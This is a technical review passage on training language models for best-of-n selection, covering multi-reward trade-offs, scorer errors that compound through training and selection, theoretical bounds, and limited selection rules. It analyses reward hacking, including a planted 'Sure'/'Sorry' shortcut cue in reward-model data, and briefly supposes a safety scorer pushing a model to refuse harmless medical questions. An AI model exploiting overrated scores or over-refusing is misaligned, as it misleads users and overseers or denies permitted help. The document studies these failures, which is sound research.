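The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data and Alpaca 7B, another open model. The researchers trained for best-of-four on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied the weights to trace a trade-off curve. They adjusted $\beta$ during training to target a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. This is a tight limit, since a policy that only discarded responses could drop just 10% of the reference policy's probability mass. Reward models with 4 billion parameters scored responses during training, and larger ones based on a 32-billion-parameter model were used to evaluate the results.

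With best-of-four selection, meta-alignment gave better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary training. Without selection, it did not beat ordinary training, which directly optimizes the weighted sum of the rewards for single responses. The pattern was similar for best-of-eight and for Mistral 7B.

Some of this gain probably doesn't depend on having two rewards. When one reward has all the weight, the method is training for best-of-four on that reward, which can help on its own, as earlier sections showed. A useful comparison would be a policy trained for best-of-four on the combined score.

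### How much do several rewards add?

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. Its method, VPO, has a model write three answers in one run, so that each can differ from those before it. VPO then weights the reward's components, such as finding the right evidence and giving the right final answer, in many random ways and scores the set by its best answer under each weighting. The table shows the best score among 30 answers under one fixed weighting.

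| Training | Reading questions (MuSiQue) | Mazes | Chain reasoning (EUREQA) | Tool use (ToolRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Max@k, fixed weighting | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Several answers per run, fixed weighting | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

On the reading questions and mazes, max@k training with one fixed reward achieved most of VPO's gain over GRPO, and on tool use it did slightly better than VPO. In the mazes, the untrained model scored 0.714, higher than any of the trained models.

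Performance averaged over many reward weightings is a closer match to the problem of serving different users. On the reading questions, VPO averaged 0.856 for the best of three answers, compared with 0.841 for GRPO with three times as many training runs per prompt. VPO gave no advantage on a chat dataset whose five rewards nearly agreed, and on programming problems it did worse than GRPO with a single sample.

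The benefit is clearer when one response can't satisfy several rewards. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with seven competing color rewards, applying MaxPO's advantages to each reward separately. They generated 12 images per prompt and averaged the best score for each color. This average was 0.236 before training, 0.227 after ordinary GRPO and 0.370 after their method.

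### What the system needs to know about its users

The developer has to choose the family of rewards before training. In the two-user example, a third user might want $y=0.5$. With the policy trained for best-of-eight, all eight responses would lie below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 26% of the time. *FleetPilot* (2026) points out that selection can't return anything better than the best candidate, and that producing more candidates raises the cost.

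The system also needs a selector for each user. With two samples from the uniform policy, a user's expected reward is 0.83 if the selector always picks the better response for that user and 0.50 if it always picks the worse one. If the selector's mistakes are random, it has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the compromise policy's reward of 0.75.

Current reward models are close to that level on one test of personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of good responses that differ mainly in whether they meet a particular user's needs. The best model chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. The main test gave the models no information about the user, so a personalized selector might do better. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adapts reward models to new users from a few comparisons, with up to 50 pairs per user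 in one dataset.

Takakura and colleagues note that users can also choose among the responses themselves, so the provider doesn't need to know their preferences. This removes the need for a learned selector, but each user has to read several responses. If the provider knows the preference, it could train a separate model for each reward, which requires storing them all, or state the preference in the prompt. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried giving a maze model the desired weighting as an input, but the model learned to ignore it. Takakura and colleagues expect prompts to work less well for preferences that are hard to put into words.

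## What happens when the scorer that selects is wrong?

Training for selection makes high-scoring responses more likely, and selection then returns the highest-scoring one. If the scorer overrates some responses, both steps make those responses more common.

### How training and selection compound an error

Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are flawed, perhaps because they cite an invented source, and the scorer ranks all of them above every sound response. On the quantile line, they fill the range from 0.98 to 1. Suppose also that the flawed responses are actually the worst, that the scorer ranks the sound ones correctly relative to each other, and that the same scorer supplies the training reward and selects the final answer.

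Best-of-four returns a flawed response if any of the four draws is flawed. The reference policy produces a flawed response 2% of the time, so best-of-four returns one with probability $1-0.98^4$, or 7.8%. Training makes each draw more likely to be flawed. At a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, the exponential policy (the optimum of ordinary RLHF on the calibrated reward) produces a flawed response 4.3% of the time, so best-of-four returns one about 16% of the time. The top-tenth policy multiplies the flawed share by 2.825, to 5.65%, and best-of-four then returns a flawed response about 21% of the time.

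The table also includes the policy trained with the reward $\frac{16}{7}u^7$, which is close to the best choice for four samples. The win rates compare each policy with the reference policy when both use best-of-four.

| Policy | Flawed, single sample | Flawed, best-of-four | Win rate by the scorer | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | 7.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Exponential (ordinary RLHF) | 4.3% | 16.1% | 67.6% | 59% |
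| Top-tenth | 5.7% | 20.8% | 70.9% | 58% |
| Trained with $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ | 7.4% | 26.6% | 72.9% | 54% |

The three trained policies rank in the opposite order when judged by true win rate instead of score. The reward designed for best-of-four loses its advantage over ordinary RLHF once about 0.8% of the reference policy's responses are flawed in this way.

A standard accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because this scorer orders about 96% of pairs of reference responses correctly. The problem depends on which scores the flawed responses receive. If the same 2% of flawed responses were spread evenly over all scores, every policy in the table would return a flawed response 2% of the time, with or without selection.

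The example also assumes that training never uses the true reward, unlike Chow and colleagues' method.

### What theory says about best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze selection from a fixed policy. They define the scorer's error $\varepsilon$ as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards over that policy's responses. They then ask how far the selected response falls short of a target policy with a high true reward.

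The answer depends on how often the sampled policy already produces what the target would produce. Huang and colleagues call this coverage, in a different sense from the share of problems solved, and measure it with a coefficient $C$. If the target picks at random from the best 5% of the policy's responses, $C$ is 20. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough $n$, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

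$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.

The first term shrinks with more samples because at least one good candidate becomes more likely. The second grows because a larger set is also more likely to contain a candidate that the scorer badly overrates. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the second term rises from 0.1 for four samples to 0.8 for 256.

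Even with the best $n$, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's error. So making the error eight times smaller cuts the bound only by a factor of four. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in the worst case, although another selection method can achieve a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$.

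The InferenceTimePessimism method weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to responses that score below it. A separate parameter sets the threshold, so drawing more samples doesn't make selection more extreme.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, using up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's own answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The researchers chose the best threshold parameter for each test but did not tune $n$, so the comparison favors their method. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because the answers were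 either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a suitable $n$ is nearly optimal in that case.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026) also studies selection alone, but it reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n because success here means the true win rate over a single response from the original policy. It measures scorer error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of pairs of that policy's responses that the scorer orders wrongly. The loss from scorer error is at most about $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$. A second term covers target responses that are too rare under the original policy for $n$ samples to find. With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n's worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any selection method can achieve.

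The two results are compatible. The worst cases for expected reward rely on rare responses with very high rewards, which can change an average considerably but have little effect on a win rate. The favorable win-rate result offers little reassurance where a few errors could do great harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one count as the same loss.

### Limiting the strength of selection

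Even when measured by win rate, best-of-n deteriorates if $n$ is too large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality* proposes a variant that draws $N$ responses and returns a random one from the top $N/M$ by score. With $N=100$ and $M=4$, it picks at random from the best 25. Drawing more samples makes the cutoff more precise but never makes any response much more than $M$ times as likely as it was without selection.

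The temperature in soft best-of-n, described earlier, limits how strongly the scores influence selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how selecting on an imperfect reward model can reduce true performance.

The table applies these rules to the reference policy in the example with 2% flawed responses. The last three rows assume a very large number of samples and use settings that make the top-scoring responses four times as likely. Scores are quantiles from 0 to 1, and win rates are against a single reference response.

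| Selection rule | Flawed response returned | Win rate by the scorer | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 7.8% | 80.0% | 74.2% |
| Best-of-100 | 86.7% | 99.0% | 14.0% |
| Random choice from the top quarter | 8.0% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, $\beta=0.125$ | 7.8% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Soft best-of-n, temperature 0.255 | 7.7% | 76.5% | 70.8% |

Best-of-100 almost always draws a flawed response and returns it. The three limited rules return flawed responses about as often as best-of-four, however many samples they draw. Choosing from the top quarter has the highest true win rate because it discards everything below the cutoff. Soft best-of-n still sometimes returns poor responses. The right limit depends on the error rate, which a developer would have to estimate from responses with reliable labels.

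In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adapt the limit to each prompt. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the gap between a response's score and the maximum follows a power law. When few responses score near the maximum, they recommend strong selection, since cautious selection would rarely return the best responses. They recommend more caution when many responses score near the maximum, because best-of-n is then more likely to select responses whose extreme scores overstate their quality.

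Hsu and colleagues' method estimates the shape of this upper tail from the candidates' scores and adjusts a penalty that ranges between KL divergence and the stricter chi-squared divergence used by InferenceTimePessimism. They report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with several generators and reward models.

However, the shape of the score distribution can't show which responses are wrong. In the example above, the distribution is the same whether the top 2% of responses are excellent or flawed, so a tail-based rule would treat both cases alike.

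Using several scorers could add the missing information. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines ensembles of generative and reward models at inference time and adjusts the reference model's temperature. An ensemble generally helps to the extent that its members overrate different responses. If two scorers each overrated a different 2% of responses, taking the lower of their scores would remove the overrating. But reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share some errors.

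### Why these limits don't undo training

All these methods limit how far selection moves from the policy that generates the candidates, but not how far training has already moved that policy. Choosing at random from the top quarter of candidates returns a flawed response 8% of the time with the reference policy, but about 30% of the time with the policy trained on $\frac{16}{7}u^7$.

If training makes any response at most $w$ times as likely and best-of-n makes it at most $n$ times as likely, the two together can make it up to $nw$ times as likely as under the reference policy. For the policy trained with $\frac{16}{7}u^7$, $w$ is 4.2, so with four samples that limit is about 17.

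The same factor, $w$, appears in the theoretical results if the developer measured the scorer's error on reference responses. Repeating the proofs for a trained policy changes the error term from $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt{nw}\,\varepsilon$ in the expected-reward analysis and multiplies the error term by $w$ in the win-rate analysis. Both are upper bounds, so the actual harm may be smaller. A developer could get a tighter bound by measuring the error again on the trained policy's responses, and could reduce the error by training the reward model on them.

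InfAlign's inference-time win rate adds another complication, because the reference policy it compares against also uses selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality* extends its bound to comparisons with other policies, provided the comparison policy makes no response more than $L$ times as likely as the original policy does. The error term grows by a factor of $L$. If the reference policy uses best-of-n, $L$ equals $n$.

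Hsu and colleagues describe training for selection as a way to improve coverage, which means making near-optimal responses easier to sample. But their bound also includes the scorer's average error on the generator's responses. Training that moves probability towards responses the scorer overrates increases this error, which could cancel the benefit of better coverage.

A KL penalty gives only limited protection, since $w$ is already 4.2 in the example at a KL divergence of 0.131 nats. Huang and colleagues note that the optimum under a KL penalty can fail to achieve their best guarantee, whatever the value of $\beta$. A chi-squared penalty can achieve it, because it penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. Using such a penalty when training for selection is a natural next step. Huang and colleagues list designing training and selection together as future work, and cite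 InfAlign and Chow and colleagues' work.

### InfAlign's test of reward hacking

Balashankar and colleagues say that calibration reduces reward hacking, and they describe a test of this in an appendix. They planted a misleading cue in the data used to train the reward models. Each preferred response began with "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data and with "Sure" in the helpfulness data. A reward model could therefore learn to score responses by their opening phrase instead of their quality.

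For the evaluation, they added the phrases to the *unpreferred* responses, so a reward model that had learned the shortcut would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than the uncalibrated ones for both kinds of data. The paper gives the accuracies only in a chart.

This result doesn't show that InfAlign-CTRL resists reward hacking. The calibrated models in the test were trained differently, with a loss on individual responses. InfAlign-CTRL's quantiles never reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model scores a bad response higher because it begins with "Sure", the quantiles won't favor the other response. The higher accuracy must therefore come from the training loss.

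The test also measures the accuracy of reward models on fixed pairs of responses. It doesn't train a policy against those models or apply best-of-n, so it leaves out both steps that compound errors.

Using quantiles instead of raw scores prevents a single extreme score from dominating training. But a flawed response keeps its rank, and the exponential transformation for best-of-n then increases the reward for the highest ranks.

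### What happens if the selector is removed?

A developer may train a model for best-of-n and later serve single samples from it to reduce cost or delay. If the developer releases the weights, other people may also run the model without the selector. Users then see the bad responses that best-of-n training leaves for the selector to discard.

Worst-of-n training, designed for attacks in which someone resamples until the model gives a harmful response, targets exactly these responses.

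The next table compares the three rewards at a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, assuming an accurate scorer. "Bad" means in the lowest tenth of the reference policy's responses.

| Training reward | Single-sample win rate | Bad response in one sample | At least one bad response in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 10.0% | 34% |
| Identity, $u$ | 64.6% | 3.8% | 14% |
| Best-of-four, $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ | 61.4% | 7.2% | 26% |
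| Worst-of-four, $-\frac{16}{7}(1-u)^7$ | 60.8% | 0.8% | 3% |

Without the selector, the policy trained for best-of-four gives a bad response almost twice as often as ordinary RLHF and about nine times as often as worst-of-four training. It still gives fewer bad responses than the reference policy, because raising the probability of top responses slightly lowers that of all others. The selector hides these differences between the trained policies, because for every one in the table, all four draws are bad at once less than 0.01% of the time. An evaluation of only selected responses would therefore miss the problem, which testing single samples would reveal.

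The KL penalty doesn't prevent this either, since all three trained policies have the same KL divergence. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for log-linear models, a simple class whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term, the penalized objective has the same solution as training on the reward and the original fine-tuning data together. This preserves the model's average fit to the original data but doesn't specifically reduce its worst responses.

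Worst-of-n training is also vulnerable to scorer errors, but mainly at the bottom of the range. If a safety scorer gives harmless answers to medical questions its lowest scores, training will suppress those answers and the model may refuse too often. If the scorer rates a harmful response as safe, training will not suppress it. But worst-of-four training makes the highest-scoring responses only 1.3 times as likely, versus 4.2 times for best-of-four, so it amplifies overrated responses much less.
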